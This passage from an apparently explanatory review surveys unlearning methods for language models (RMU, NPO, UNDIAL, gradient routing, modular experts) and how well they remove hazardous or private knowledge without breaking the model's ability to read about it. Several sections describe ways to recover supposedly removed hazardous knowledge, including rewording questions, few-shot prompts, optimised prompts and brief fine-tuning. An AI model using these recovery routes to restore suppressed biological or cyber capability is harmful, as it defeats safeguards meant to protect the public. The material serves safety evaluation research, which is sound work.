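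After the cut, the model was also slow to relearn biology. When trained again on what it seemed to have forgotten, it took 350 steps to match an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted text, took only 50.

Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted text, since models this small do too badly on question-answering tests. They didn't test whether it could still read about biology. They expect that a model could still use biological information in its prompt, as models trained on filtered text can. The prediction scores give a slight reason for doubt. The model predicts each word of an article from the words before it, so the earlier text can supply some of the information it needs. It still did worse on a broad range of words in biology articles, which suggests that the earlier text didn't make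 up for what the model had lost. But those words may have stated facts that the earlier text didn't contain.

The researchers also used gradient routing to remove Spanish from a model trained on the same children's stories in English and Spanish, so the method isn't specific to facts. In this case, it removed a language's grammar and vocabulary but kept the kind of stories told in it. Even when a fifth of the Spanish text was left unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. Gradient routing can apparently separate whatever the labels separate, so its success with biology doesn't show that models trained normally store facts and language separately.

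### Larger models and neighbouring subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the idea up to models with five billion weights. They added a small module to each layer for every chosen subject, so that after one training run a developer can remove the modules for any combination of subjects. At every model size, a model without a subject's modules performed much like one that had never trained on that subject.

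In their experiment on children's stories, the researchers switched off the module for stories about deadlines, and the model still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model did 61% of the way through training. Simple stories about deadlines presumably share most of their words and grammar with other stories, so a model can learn most of what it needs from other text. The loss on biology articles was far greater, perhaps partly because much of their vocabulary appears nowhere else, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

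Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, showed that knowledge of a subject can be moved into removable parts of a model even after the model has learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. They added new experts to each layer, then trained the new ones on hazardous biology and the old ones on general text. Finally, they removed the new experts and used a little RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge left in the old ones.

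One model, Qwen3.5, scored 32.4% on WMDP without the new experts and 80.8% with them, with every other weight the same. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and guessing would give 25%. This is strong evidence that the experts contained something essential for answering those questions. The model's scores with and without them differed by only 2.9 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

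But the damage to general knowledge was uneven. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the fall from the original scores. Shilov and colleagues saw the same tendency in articles on medicine and chemistry. A passage about the removed subject is likely to use terms from these neighbouring subjects without explaining them. A model that had lost its facts about warfarin and many of those about enzymes might understand little of the sentence "Fluconazole blocks CYP2C9".

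## Does making a model forget a subject also stop it reading about that subject?

Unlearning a subject usually makes a model worse at reading about it, and after some methods the model can't read about it at all. Peng and colleagues found this by giving models passages that contained the answers to questions they had just unlearned. They also found that a small addition to the training prevents most of the damage.

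Unlearning rarely involves finding the weights that hold a fact. Researchers usually continue a model's training with a new loss, and the training settles which weights change. The loss nearly always has two parts:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and α sets the weight of this loss. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

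### Making the answer less likely

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set. Its forget loss is the average, over all the tokens in the forget set, of

log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gives to token x_t after the tokens before it. Training lowers this number, which makes the text less likely. Suppose the forget set says that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. Cutting the probability of "Karachi" from 0.9 to 0.09 lowers its logarithm by 2.3, and cutting it again to 0.009 lowers it by another 2.3. The loss has no minimum, so the training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, warn that this can make the whole model collapse. Adding a retain loss gives a method called gradient difference, which is less destructive.

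Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the penalty fade as the answer becomes unlikely. Its forget loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's probability in the new model divided by its probability in the original one, and β controls how soon the penalty fades. At the start r is 1, and the pressure to make the answer less likely is the same as in gradient ascent. If β is 1, the pressure falls to 18% of that once the answer is ten times less likely than before, and to 2% once it is a hundred times less likely.

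UNDIAL relabels the forget set instead. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. UNDIAL takes the original model's scores z, subtracts a fixed amount γ from the score of the token that actually comes next, and converts the result into a new set of probabilities, q. It then trains the model to match them by minimising

−Σ q(v) log p(v)

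summed over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the original model gives "Karachi" 90%, "Lahore" 8% and "Delhi" 2%. Subtracting 4.5 from the score for "Karachi" divides its weight by about 90, so the new targets are roughly 9%, 73% and 18%. The training has a definite end point, and the other cities keep their relative positions.

These losses can affect reading because the forget set contains questions and answers but no prompts in which a passage supplies the answer. Training can make "Karachi" less likely after "Where did Hina Ameen grow up?" by weakening the stored link between them or by making the model avoid "Karachi" whenever Hina Ameen comes up. Either change can lower the loss equally well, but the second makes the model avoid the right answer even when a passage states it. Peng and colleagues think this happens with NPO. They argue that gradient ascent also corrupts the activations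 for words in the forget set, which makes those words harder to use as evidence. They think UNDIAL should do less harm because it trains the model towards new targets and doesn't just penalise the old answers.

### Scrambling the activations

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the activations in the middle of the network and ignores the model's answers. Its full loss is

‖a_new − c·u‖² on forget text + α × ‖a_new − a_old‖² on retain text

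Here a_new and a_old are the activations of the new and original models at a chosen layer, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push. The loss pushes activations on forget text towards one meaningless point and keeps activations on all other text where they were.

The method came from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The researchers originally wanted to give the model the activations of a novice, so they measured how its activations differed between prompts such as "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it, and pushed them in the novice direction. They later found that a random direction worked just as well, because the method worked by making the activations much larger.

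A model with random activations may not be able to follow anything, even an introductory article that a novice could follow. RMU's forget loss applies to every token of the forget text, so in an article about warfarin it would scramble the activations for "enzyme" and "clotting" as well as for the drug's name. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, the method mostly works by flooding the model with "junk" when it processes text on the forgotten subject, which makes its output incoherent. The loss is computed the same way whether the text is an answer the model is about to give or a passage the user has pasted in.

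The retain loss doesn't protect such passages either, because it covers other text. *The WMDP Benchmark* used general Wikipedia articles as the retain set. The researchers had also collected harmless biology papers, but the method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. Similar text could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

Circuit breaking, which researchers developed to stop models from producing harmful answers, pushes activations away from where they were and names no destination. Its forget loss is

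max(0, cos(a_new, a_old))

where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Once they are at right angles, the loss is zero and the push stops. Like RMU, it also has a term that keeps activations on retain text close to the original. It should cause similar trouble for reading, because a passage on the forgotten subject would also produce activations unlike any that the later layers learned to use.

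Fang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by changing only feed-forward layers, which they regard as the store of facts. They leave attention alone because it brings together information from the prompt. That is sensible but probably not enough. *The WMDP Benchmark* also applied RMU only to feed-forward layers. The attention heads in later layers were intact, but they received activations that the altered feed-forward layers had scrambled.

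### Questions about invented authors

Peng and colleagues used the TOFU benchmark, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. No model can have learned about these authors in pretraining, so researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then make it unlearn some. In the main experiment, they made the models unlearn 5% of the data. The two models were Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, which have about two billion and eight billion weights respectively.

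They compared gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, UNDIAL, RMU and a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that trains the model to prefer refusing over giving the right answer. They asked each model closed-book questions about the forgotten authors, and then what they call contextual questions, which are the same questions with a passage that states the answer. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong, and a human who checked 120 of its marks agreed with 97.5% of them.

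All six methods made the models forget, at least by the closed-book test. All six also made Gemma worse at reading, cutting its open-book performance by 15.5% to 100%. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU reduced it to almost nothing. On Qwen, every method except UNDIAL caused a large drop in open-book performance, of 13.4% to 100%.

Peng and colleagues gave versions of Gemma a passage saying that Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, surrounded by a rich and diverse landscape that influenced her writing and her understanding of geology. They asked where she grew up and how it might have affected her work, which a person who had never heard of her could easily have answered from the passage. The NPO version answered that she grew up in Tokyo. The UNDIAL version got Karachi right but added a false detail, that her mother was an environmental scientist. The RMU version repeated "sb" over and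 over.

This also helps to explain why the reading scores fell. The model had most likely learned to fail whenever the forgotten author came up. If it had only lost its facts about Hina Ameen, it could still have copied the answer from the passage. A general loss of ability can't explain the "sb" answer either, because RMU left Gemma about as good as the other methods did, or slightly better, on questions outside the forget set.

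RMU was the most successful of the six methods by the usual standards of forgetting and general ability. After RMU, both models scored zero on closed-book questions and lost little performance on other material. Researchers who ran only those tests would have chosen RMU, even though it did some of the worst damage to reading.

### A penalty for failing to read

Peng and colleagues added a third term to the loss, which keeps the model's answers to contextual questions close to those of the original model. For a question q and a passage c, it is

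KL(p_new(· | q, c) ‖ p_old(· | q, c)) = Σ p_new log(p_new / p_old)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero if they are the same. Suppose both models have the passage in the prompt, and the original model gives "Karachi" a probability of 0.95. If the new model gives it 0.05 and everything else combined 0.95, the KL is about 2.65. If the new model gives it 0.90, the KL is about 0.02.

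The original model provides the targets for this, so nobody has to write new answers. A developer can run it once on the questions to be forgotten and their passages, save its probabilities, and then start unlearning. Varying the weight on the new term over a wide range made little difference.

Peng and colleagues tested the addition mainly on NPO, RMU and UNDIAL. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Method | Closed-book, without and with the new term | Open-book, without and with the new term |
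|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.19, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.82, 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.84, 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.97, 0.98 |

The average open-book score for these three methods rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. The closed-book scores hardly changed, except that the models forgot slightly less with NPO. Performance on other material stayed about the same.

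With the new term, RMU got almost every closed-book question wrong and almost every open-book question right, so forgetting didn't have to damage reading. The damage was a side effect of loss functions that didn't account for reading. Without the new term, better reading seemed to require less forgetting. UNDIAL preserved reading best of the three methods on both models, but it still answered nearly two-fifths of the closed-book questions correctly, more than a model that had never seen the forget set would.

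The results were similar on a second set of invented facts, which described sales contracts between companies. In this set, the facts to forget were entangled with the facts to keep. RMU's open-book score rose from 0.25 to 1.00 in one experiment and from 0 to 0.80 in another.

### Missing facts, or a rule about passages?

A model could score low on closed-book questions and high on open-book ones because training removed the facts but left its reading ability intact, or because it still holds the facts but has learned a rule such as "answer questions about Hina Ameen only when there is a passage".

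With RMU, a rule of this kind seems almost unavoidable. The forget loss trains the model to produce scrambled activations when it processes a question about Hina Ameen and its answer. The new term trains it to answer the same question normally when a passage comes before it. To do both, the model has to respond to whether there is a passage, or perhaps just to the instruction to answer from the given context, which opened every contextual prompt. NPO and UNDIAL are harder to judge, because a model could in principle satisfy their forget losses by losing the link between Hina Ameen and Karachi. It would then need no special rule, since it would have no answer without a passage.

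The scores of 0.95 and above also come from an easy test. The passage was the correct answer from TOFU, often a single sentence, so the model could copy it. The model had also trained on those same questions and passages through the new term.

Peng and colleagues therefore tried harder versions on Gemma. In one, the passage was longer and supported the answer less directly. For example, the model had to infer from a description of Hina Ameen's work on sediments and minerals that she wrote about geology. In the other, the prompt contained both the right answer and a wrong one.

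| Method | Long passage, without and with the new term | Contradictory passage, without and with the new term |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.58, 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.01, 0.61 | 0.01, 0.65 |
| UNDIAL | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.60, 0.85 |

The improvement carried over to passages the models had not trained on, so they had learned more than a list of permitted answers. The new term made all three methods almost perfect on the short passages, but RMU did much worse than the other two on the long ones. Some of RMU's recovery seems to have depended on the form of the training prompts. When the prompt included five wrong answers alongside the right one, RMU's score fell to 0.35, while UNDIAL's was still 0.82.

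A passage that doesn't contain the answer would make a more revealing test. Suppose the prompt contains a paragraph about the weather in Lima, followed by a question about where Hina Ameen grew up. A model that still has the fact but has learned to give it only when there is a passage might answer "Karachi", while a model that has lost the fact couldn't. In all the open-book tests that Peng and colleagues describe, the passage supported the right answer, so those tests can't distinguish between the two. If a model had learned a more careful rule, such as repeating only what the passage contains, the Lima test wouldn't reveal the stored fact either. Finding it would take other methods, such as training the model further to see how quickly the fact returns.

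For some purposes, it is enough for a model to follow a rule about what it says. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting a person or event as not producing facts about it unless the prompt already states them. The paper writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts). If the prompt doesn't contain a fact about the target, the prompt and answer taken together must not contain it either.

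This definition allows a model to repeat a passage, but taken literally it forbids much of what people mean by understanding one. Suppose a model has forgotten warfarin and reads in a passage that CYP2C9 breaks the drug down and that fluconazole blocks CYP2C9. A good reader would conclude that fluconazole raises the level of warfarin in the blood. But if the original model knew this fact about warfarin and the passage doesn't state it, inferring it violates the definition. Researchers who want a model to still understand text about a forgotten subject need a definition that lets it infer forgotten facts from what it has just read.

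TOFU also makes it easier to remove facts about a subject without harming the model's ability to read about it, because the meanings of ordinary words such as "geology" don't depend on facts about Hina Ameen. If a model forgot a whole science and many of its terms, a sentence stating the answer would help it much less.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Unlearning also damages neighbouring subjects, much as cutting out parts of a model does. *The WMDP Benchmark* used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computing from the model Zephyr-7B. Its average score on MMLU exam questions barely moved, from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. Its score on college biology, a less closely related subject, fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

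The researchers also tried removing harmless subjects from the same model.

| Subject removed | Score on it, before and after | Related subject to keep | Score on it, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7%, 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3%, 37.0% |
| Physics | 38.8%, 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6%, 29.2% |
| Economics | 60.2%, 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6%, 41.2% |

Performance on jurisprudence fell much more than on the other two subjects. Jurisprudence shares both facts and vocabulary with law, so the model may have lost knowledge it needed for the questions, or RMU may have scrambled its activations whenever a legal term appeared. The tests were closed-book, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

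Later work has also found that the damage depends on distance from the forgotten subject. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that it is greatest on the forget set, smaller on other material from the same field, and smallest, but still present, on distant subjects. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured distance by comparing activations inside the model, and found that performance fell most on the retained examples closest to the forget set. This is a reason to expect the model to have trouble reading about the forgotten subject, since an article on that subject should be closer to the forget set than any article on a neighbouring one.

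*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing reading. It put a WMDP question on a hazardous subject before an ordinary exam question and scored only the answer to the exam question. The original Zephyr model got 55.9% of these right. After RMU it got 29.5%, though it still got 56.5% on the exam questions alone. In another example, the RMU-treated model answered "chlorophyll" when it was asked "What pigment gives plants their green color?", but answered "This is a saaaa" when a few lines mentioning biosecurity came before the question.

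The model hadn't forgotten chlorophyll, because it had given the right answer a moment earlier. Text related to the forgotten subject had disrupted its processing of everything that followed. One paragraph on the forgotten subject in a long report could presumably disrupt the model's processing of the text after it, even for someone interested only in the rest of the report.

Ling and colleagues blame the place where the activations end up. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU move them away from their original position but don't ensure that they land anywhere the later layers can use. Their own method stores 5,000 sets of activations from ordinary text, called anchors. For each token of forget text, it finds the three nearest anchors and draws the token's activations towards them by minimising

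Σ w_j (1 − cos(a, r_j))

where a is the token's activations, r_j is an anchor, and the weight w_j is larger for nearer anchors. The method needs a retain loss as well. Without one, Zephyr's score on ordinary exam questions fell to 26.8%.

To test their explanation, they reversed the sign of the forget loss, so that it pushed activations away from the anchors.

| Direction | Hazardous biology | Ordinary questions alone | Ordinary questions after a WMDP question |
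|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the anchors | 29.3% | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| Away from the anchors | 29.5% | 57.1% | 24.0% |

The two versions forgot equally well and had almost the same general ability, but one did far better on text near the forgotten subject. This is good evidence that the disruption comes from how a method removes knowledge rather than from the absence of that knowledge. Still, 43.0% is well short of the original model's 55.9%. On Qwen3-8B the advantage was smaller, with 50.6% for the new method and 44.5% for RMU, against 73.0% before unlearning. The test questions were also all about other subjects, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could answer questions about the forgotten subject from a passage.

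Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that the right training loss depends on what the model should unlearn. For dangerous knowledge, they used a variant of RMU that compares the directions of activations and ignores their size. The same loss reduced toxic language by only 2 to 3%. A different loss, which removed a "toxicity" direction from the activations at nine layers, reduced it by 6 to 24%. They suggest that models represent facts and toxic language differently, so we shouldn't expect one procedure to remove both.

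But they measured what the models kept only by the overall MMLU score. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, even a collapse like the one in jurisprudence would lower the average by only about 0.6 points. They also propose scoring unlearning by multiplying how much a model has forgotten by how much general ability it retains. A model that produced nonsense whenever a passage mentioned the forgotten subject could still score very well. If different aims need different losses, as Atil and colleagues argue, they also need different tests, including a reading test when a developer wants the model to still understand text about the subject.

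### Should reading survive?

Peng and colleagues want a model to still be able to read material it was made to forget when that material is protected but harmless, such as someone's own records or a chapter of a copyrighted book.

The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) would reserve "unlearning" for making a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. By this standard, RMU failed on TOFU, because a model that had never trained on Hina Ameen should be able to read a sentence about her as well as one about any other unfamiliar person. The paper treats refusing harmful requests and suppressing knowledge of a subject as different aims, which often depend on a developer's policy.

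For hazardous subjects, developers usually want to stop the model from helping with something, so its ability to read about the subject may be a weakness. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical failure in safety work as a skill that is suppressed but recoverable. If putting a document in the prompt counts as recovering the skill, the unlearning has failed when the model can understand that document.

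*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with an example about animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because they are needed for other animals. A user can therefore define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. Deleting "striped" would prevent this but would also damage what the model has learned about zebras.

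In their notation, if M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning and X is a question about the forgotten subject, then

M(X) ≈ M̂(prompt + X)

with a suitable prompt. They call this "ununlearning". It would work even on a model that had never seen the word "tiger", so a better unlearning method can't prevent it. They conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out, although they expect filters to have limits too. They also call for ways to restrict a model's reasoning about a forbidden subject however the user phrases the prompt. Privacy is expressly outside their argument.

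Shumailov and colleagues support their claim with an argument rather than an experiment, and the argument's strength depends on how much information the user has to supply. Anyone who can define a tiger already knows what one is, so the model can only help them draw conclusions from the definition. One sentence is enough to define a tiger, but explaining how warfarin interacts with other drugs might take a textbook, and a user without the textbook gains little from a model that could read it. Removing the facts is therefore somewhat useful even if the model can still understand text about the subject. It is least useful against people who have the right documents and need help understanding them.

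Suppressing comprehension also has drawbacks, many of which would affect people with good reasons to read about the subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that unlearning could make models less useful to defenders, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It suggests giving approved users the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. Results from Ling and colleagues show that the drawbacks can also affect people who aren't asking about the subject.

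A developer removing someone's tax records would include the loss term that preserves the model's ability to read about them, but one removing a hazardous subject might leave it out. A developer who wanted to remove both from one model could apply the term only to the tax records. But if the term trains the model to rely on any passage supplied in the prompt, the model might also get better at reading about the hazardous subject.

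## How can one tell whether a fact has gone or is only harder to get out?

No test can prove that a fact has gone from a model, but some are much harder to pass than others. Most unlearned models that fail an ordinary question about a fact can answer it again after a little more training. A few unlearning methods from 2026 are much more resistant to this retraining.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it would take for a fact to be gone. Their example is the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and the model had learned that from its training text. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the model should end up with the same weights in both cases, apart from random variation in training. If Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning procedure,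 then

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another. At zero, nobody can work out the year from the weights by any method. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess, since general knowledge already rules out a founding date a million years ago.

Researchers can't measure this quantity directly in a large model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that they also can't afford to retrain one without the forget set for comparison. They therefore rely on weaker tests.

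### Asking the question

The simplest test is to have the model complete a sentence such as "Pac-Man came out in the year". Researchers often record only the model's most likely answer. If the model gives "1981" a probability of 40% and the correct "1980" a probability of 30%, it will fail this test every time. But if someone samples ten answers according to those probabilities, the chance that at least one is "1980" is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns that recording only the top answer may underestimate what a model retains. It also matters how the probability of "1980" compares with that of other years, because a model that had lost the fact might still spread its guesses over the early 1980s.

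A multiple-choice question can detect weaker knowledge because the model only has to recognise the right answer, but the options may give the answer away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found this flaw in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. Random guessing among the four options should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models that saw the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%.

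All three models picked the right option for the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed these, leaving 868. One of their models, trained on unfiltered text, scored 73.3% on the 405 questions and 43.2% on the rest. A model trained without most of the relevant text scored 49.1% on the 405 and 34.7% on the rest. So a score well above 25% on the original benchmark doesn't show that a model knows the subject. Removing the 405 may also discard a few questions that do test knowledge, because someone who knows a subject can sometimes rule out an option as false without seeing the question.

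The second repaired set has 1,076 questions and leaves the options out of the prompt. The researchers calculate a score for each of the four answers separately:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(token)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The model's choice is the answer with the highest score. Dividing by n stops short answers from having an advantage. Suppose a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a four-token answer has 0.4 for every token. Their scores are −1.15 and −0.92, so the longer answer wins, although the model is less likely to write it out in full. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above". A model can't compare options in this format, so it can't exploit their lengths. But it may fail a question because it would have put the right answer in different words.

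### Asking it differently

A model trained to avoid one kind of question may still answer another. An early example is "Who's Harry Potter", a model whose developers tried to remove everything it knew about the books. It did well on the developers' own measure of how familiar it still was with them. But Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that it answered questions about Harry Potter about as well as the original model.

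Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried to remove all of biology from two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set. They used two methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU is gradient ascent with a term that preserves the model's behaviour on other text. They then translated the test questions, replaced technical terms with common words, rewrote the questions as poems, or put five answered questions on another subject before them.

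Llama's biology score fell from 69.6% to 11.7% after LLMU, and five answered chemistry questions raised it to 39.6%. The lower score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so missing knowledge alone can't explain it. The model chose an option on only about a fifth of the questions, and 57.2% of those answers were right. With the chemistry examples, it chose an option on about 62% of the questions and got 64.3% of those right. The examples seem to have made the model answer much more often but only slightly more accurately. We would expect this if the model still had a lot of biology knowledge, though it may have been answering the easier questions.

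After RMU, the same model was right on only 34.2% of the questions it answered, and on 42.4% with the most helpful examples. RMU seems to make the knowledge harder to get out by asking questions. These figures come from whichever rewording worked best, so they make each model look somewhat more knowledgeable than a single rewording would. But nobody can try every rewording, so these tests may miss some facts the model still has.

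Researchers can also have a computer search for a prompt that brings back the lost answers. This is a stronger test, but the prompt itself may supply information. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a 100-token prompt of this kind that had raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio to about 55%. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so specifying the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,430 bits, and the prompt could hold about 1,500.

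That calculation shows that the prompt could have contained the answers, but not that it did. Feng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small model until it had memorised the test, searched for a prompt that worked well on that model, and gave the prompt to the original model. The original's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had never been through unlearning and had no hidden knowledge to recover. Another model given a prompt of this kind scored 53.9% when it had to choose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The prompts may mainly help models choose between options.

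Feng and colleagues also recommend measuring the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a five-token prompt is enough to produce a 40-token sentence, the ratio is 8, and most of the sentence must have come from the weights. They note that the "Who's Harry Potter" model had the same ratio as the original model on text from the books. A high ratio is strong evidence that a model has memorised a text, but a low one proves little, because a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular sentence about it.

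### Reading the activations

A model might represent a fact internally without ever stating it. To look for this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations as input. For true and false statements about Harry Potter, a probe might calculate

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where a is the list of activations. Training sets the numbers in w and b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher then tries the probe on new statements. By this kind of evidence, Lynch and colleagues found that the "Who's Harry Potter" model represented about as much knowledge of the books as the original did.

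However, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, and the later layers compute the answer from only the first. If the second number tends to be higher for true statements than for false ones, the probe will learn to rely on it and do well, but changing that number wouldn't change what the model writes. Brain scans have the same problem, as the experiment with the two men with global aphasia showed.

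A researcher can check whether the model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations the probe relies on and seeing whether the model's answers change. A probe can also succeed by learning a pattern in the test, such as true statements mentioning more familiar characters. Running the same kind of probe on a model that was not trained on the books would reveal this.

Information that a model contains but doesn't use can't currently help it answer, so it is poor evidence that the model knows the fact. It is still evidence that the fact hasn't gone, and further training might connect the information to the model's answers again.

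Probes can also miss facts because they examine activations, and a fact stored in the weights may not show up there. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on models treated with RMU, although people have recovered the supposedly lost knowledge from those models in other ways. RMU scrambles the activations on text about the subject to be forgotten, so a probe may find little until something undoes the scrambling.

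### Training the model again

Further training can undo unlearning. Doshi and Cooper Stickland trained their unlearned models on general web text for 1,000 steps, then repeated the biology test with the original wording.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
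| Llama, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

In most cases, 100 steps of training on general web text were enough for recovery. Such text contains some biology, but surely not enough to teach a model the subject so quickly. Doshi and Cooper Stickland conclude that unlearning taught the models to filter out certain questions but did not remove the information. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking in much the same way, but didn't help models that had never learned the subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this kind of recovery to syntax, so text on another subject may bring facts back if its sentence patterns resemble those of the forget set.

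A more common version of the test trains the model on the forgotten material itself and measures how fast its score recovers. A quick recovery could mean that the fact was still stored, or that the model understood the subject well enough to learn it again quickly. A pharmacist who has never heard that fluconazole interacts with warfarin will remember it after reading one sentence, because she already knows about enzymes and both drugs. Someone who has to learn what an enzyme is will take longer. Even if a developer achieved the ideal result, removing the facts about warfarin while leaving the model's understanding of medical text intact, the model should relearn those facts quickly, so the test could wrongly suggest that the removal had failed.

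One test is to compare how fast the model relearns the facts with how fast a model that never had them learns them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does this with facts about TOFU's invented authors. After gradient ascent or NPO, a model relearned the facts rapidly. After the paper's own method, it relearned them more slowly, but still faster than a model retrained without those authors learned them, which suggests that some information remained. For facts that a large model learned in pretraining, though, this comparison requires the full retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

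### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger found a way to tell whether a fact is gone or only harder to get out, without retraining the model from scratch. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, then trained it again on some of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, so the second training may undo a general habit of not answering but shouldn't teach the model the facts it is tested on.

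For example, suppose a model has unlearned the dates of various events. T includes the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and V includes the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980. After training on T, the model has to choose the year for Pac-Man from four options. Knowing when Juan Carlos became king doesn't help with this, so if the model chooses correctly, it either made a lucky guess or still had the date, and testing many facts rules out luck.

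Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, a version of WMDP without near-duplicates, and invented people's birthdays. Each time, T had 628 facts and V had 157. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The researchers measured the result by the

recovery rate = unlearned model's score on V after training on T / original model's score on V after training on T

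Suppose the original model gets 110 of the 157 questions right and the unlearned one gets 99, a recovery rate of 90%. If the unlearned model had lost every fact in V, it would still guess about 39 correctly, so its recovery rate would be about 35% rather than zero.

When the researchers limited the damage to other knowledge to 5%, every unlearning method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on the three sets of facts from pretraining. Even when they strengthened RMU on the historical dates until the model scored only 25% on questions about knowledge it was supposed to keep, training on T still brought back much of what it had forgotten. Nearly all the information seems to have stayed in the weights.

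The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the models had learned by fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods, which guessing could largely explain. In an earlier version of the birthday data, some names appeared twice with different dates, and the facts came back after unlearning. Once the researchers removed the duplicates, most did not come back. They suspect that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, which are easier to reverse. The reading experiments by Peng and colleagues also used invented facts learned by fine-tuning, so they may make forgetting look easier than it is for facts learned in pretraining.

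The way training text presents facts may also affect how hard they are to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models invented biographies in several forms. Facts were much harder to remove when a passage mixed them with facts the model was supposed to keep, as most ordinary text does. Repeating a fact in three wordings made it harder to remove if the other facts had only one wording each. But when all the facts had three wordings, removal became easier, so repetition alone can't explain why facts from pretraining persist.

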